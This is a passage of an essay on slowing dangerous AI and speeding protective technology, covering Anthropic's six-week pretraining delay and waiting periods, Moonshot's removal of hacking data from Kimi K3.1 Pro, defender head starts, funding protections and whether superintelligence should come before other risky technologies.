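The effect of a slowdown also depends on whether it slows only the processes AI had sped up. If every process, including deployment, ran at half speed, the unprotected period would double to 23.6 years and the risk would rise to 21%.

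For a transition risk, where only the order counts, none of the changes in the table would help, because the hazard still arrives first in every row.

### Delaying a dangerous model

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

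The AI Futures Project's model suggests that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the estimate is slightly low. The effect is small because the delay happens once and Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Such a rule applies to every new model, so its effects add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Gould and Bostock point out that researchers can keep working with the previous model, which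 is only slightly worse.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger measure, in which companies would publish audited figures for how they use their computing power and limit the share that goes to capability research. In their illustrative example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research and 4% on other research, which includes safety. Moving some of the 64% to safety would both delay the hazard and bring the protection sooner.

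| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| A 15% cap on computing power for capability research | The intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

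In the earlier example where safety research finished five months too late, only the last measure would have made up the difference. These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they aren't independent evidence. They also measure only how much later the danger arrives. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be far greater than that of a three-day delay.

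Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. The audited figures that Larsen and Dean propose would help settle such doubts.

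### Removing part of the danger

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to make a model less dangerous without delaying it. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

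The model now fails 19% of the tasks instead of the 9.5% it would have failed, but Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the two models share the same base and differ mainly in later training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Most of the hacking ability probably came from that general training, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as understanding or repairing it. If so, removing the obviously dangerous material can't remove most of the ability.

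Moonshot also published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough computing power can train it further and may be able to restore what the company removed. The measure still makes attacks somewhat harder for people who can't or won't retrain the model. It may also have made the model less useful to defenders who want to test their own systems.

### Giving defenders a head start

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected companies and open-source projects, is the clearest case of defenders getting a powerful model first. How much this helps depends on how long the head start lasts. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to The Decoder. At the start of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Once an open model catches up, the head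 start ends for good, because an open model can't be recalled.

Four months is plenty of time for Mozilla, whose browser updates itself, but many open-source projects take longer than that to fix a reported flaw. Paying people to check and fix flaws in those projects would probably add more protection than another month's head start.

Buterin worries that a head start also gives power to whoever receives it. In informal polls he ran in 2023 about technologies too dangerous for everyone to have, large majorities preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, whoever the monopolist would be. His social media followers aren't a representative sample, but a government that wants public support for giving some groups a head start may have to explain who gets early access and why.

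### Paying for protection

Solar power is the best evidence that people can change the relative speed of technologies on purpose. Panel prices fell by about 90% in the 2010s. Buterin attributes this drop to decades of climate concern, which led governments to fund research and engineers to choose the field. But solar power is a substitute for existing energy sources and has a huge market, while stockpiled respirators have no such market between pandemics.

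Nielsen explains why markets pay for some protections and not others. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, had three crashes in its first year. Its reputation never recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen calls this a "safety loop". Customers bear an obvious danger themselves, so companies lose money if they ignore it. The loop works badly when the harm falls on other people, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure, and all three are true of many catastrophic risks.

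This is a reason to fund protections deliberately. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) warns that money spent on a profitable tool may only replace money investors would have spent anyway. A donor can change more by supporting a tool that few customers will pay for, or work that AI will automate late, such as biological experiments.

Buterin has done this on a modest scale through Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021. It has paid for research on far-UVC light, cheap air-quality sensors, open-source vaccines and the early detection of epidemics. A start-up programme described by 80,000 Hours pays people's living costs for twelve weeks while they look for a defensive technology to build a business on, in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. Nobody has measured how much sooner any protection will arrive as a result.

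Taxes and liability could change incentives for every company at once. Nielsen considers a general tax on technologies that create risks for others. In a later essay summarised by Coinlive, Buterin proposes making the users, providers and developers of AI liable for the harm it does. But liability works poorly for the worst outcomes, because after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue, and no company could pay the damages.

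### When a discovery helps both sides

Many technologies are hard to classify as protective or dangerous. Nielsen gives the example of a country's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, which can destroy another country but is meant to deter attacks. Even a vaccine can support an attack if the attacker vaccinates its own side and denies the vaccine to the other. In 2019 Bostrom warned against forms of geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) that would let one person change the whole planet's weather, while others regard geoengineering as a possible protection against climate change.

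Safety research can have the same problem, because methods that make AI do what people want also make it more useful and may attract investment. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this hardly matters for something like a negotiation tool, which does little for AI research. They accept that automated alignment research could make advanced AI arrive sooner, and would weigh that against the benefit.

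Buterin replies that "freedom" and "equality" also have unclear cases, yet people still find those concepts useful. That seems right for technologies that strongly favor one side. It is hard to attack anyone with an air filter or fire-resistant building materials, the latter being one of Nielsen's own examples. For other technologies, a funder needs to compare how far each one moves the arrival dates of the hazard and of the protection against it. A discovery that brings a hazard forward by one year and its protection by three is worth having, even though it helps both sides.

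### Choosing without knowing the future

To favour the right protections, people have to predict which dangers are coming, and they have a poor record of doing so. Nielsen observes that in 2002 many people publicly feared nanotechnology and few feared superintelligence, and that by 2024 the reverse was true. A donor who followed expert opinion in 2002 might have spent everything on defences against nanoscale robots, which still don't exist.

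Refrigerators also show how a protective technology can become a hazard. Early ones used ammonia, which is poisonous, so manufacturers replaced it with chlorofluorocarbons, which are much less toxic but turned out to destroy the ozone layer. The damage was slow enough for people to notice and correct the mistake. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals, and the ozone layer is recovering.

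Waiting to deal with dangers until they are close works badly for protections that take a long time to deploy, though Nielsen is tempted by this approach. Another approach is to choose protections that cover many hazards, as clean air and wastewater monitoring do for airborne and other diseases. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also recommend aiming for benefits in the near future, which is easier to predict, and collecting good data rather than building tools around one model that will soon be obsolete. Nielsen recommends that several independent groups regularly judge what counts as protective.

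### Competitors who don't wait

A company that delays a dangerous technology may just let a less careful rival develop it first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing down but rejects a full stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could delay alone for about that long at most without losing its lead.

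A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example with rough numbers, in which a careful company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none slows down, even if all would prefer that everyone did.

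Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, they would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

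Speeding up protections requires less agreement than delaying dangerous technologies. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that one group can speed up a useful tool without anyone's permission, whereas a delay fails if a single competitor ignores it. Speeding up protections such as vaccines also draws few objections.

Nielsen nevertheless thinks Bostrom gave up on restrictions too easily. He writes that the locks on his house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition made nuclear power so expensive that companies never developed some kinds of reactor, although nobody had banned them. One supplier can also slow a whole industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen judged in 2024 that copying its technology might take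 well over a decade. Restrictions like these delay a technology, which reduces risk only if people use the time to finish and deploy a protection.

### Should advanced AI come before other dangerous technologies?

In 2002, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, partly to shorten the vulnerable period. He also thought humanity would eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence either way, and that nanotechnology would do little to reduce them. His main exception was that superintelligence might be reached by copying human brains into computers, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

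Suppose, for illustration, that introducing superintelligence carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and introducing the other technology carries a 10% risk. If superintelligence came first, it would remove the other technology's risk.

| Order | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | 30%, then nothing | 30% |
| Other technology first | 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 | 37% |
| Other technology first, and the extra time lowers AI's risk to 15% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 | 23.5% |
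| Superintelligence first, but it raises the other risk to 20% | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 | 44% |

The first two rows are Bostrom's argument. The third is the case for waiting, which fits Bostrom's later view, in *Superintelligence*, that the danger of AI itself outweighs the dangers that accumulate in the meantime. The last is Nielsen's objection that superintelligence might favour attackers.

Nanotechnology of the kind Bostrom feared hasn't arrived, while AI is already speeding up research in other fields, so AI is coming first whether or not that is the better order. People can still choose how much protection to build with today's AI before they make it much stronger. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt essentially propose building such protection first. Nielsen now thinks it at least plausible that superintelligence will be essential for developing protections, and calls the prospect unsettling.

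With the numbers above, waiting is better if it brings AI's own risk below about 22%. If each month of safety research removed 8.3% of the remaining hazard, as Gan assumes, about four months would be enough. If a month removed only 1%, it would take almost three years.
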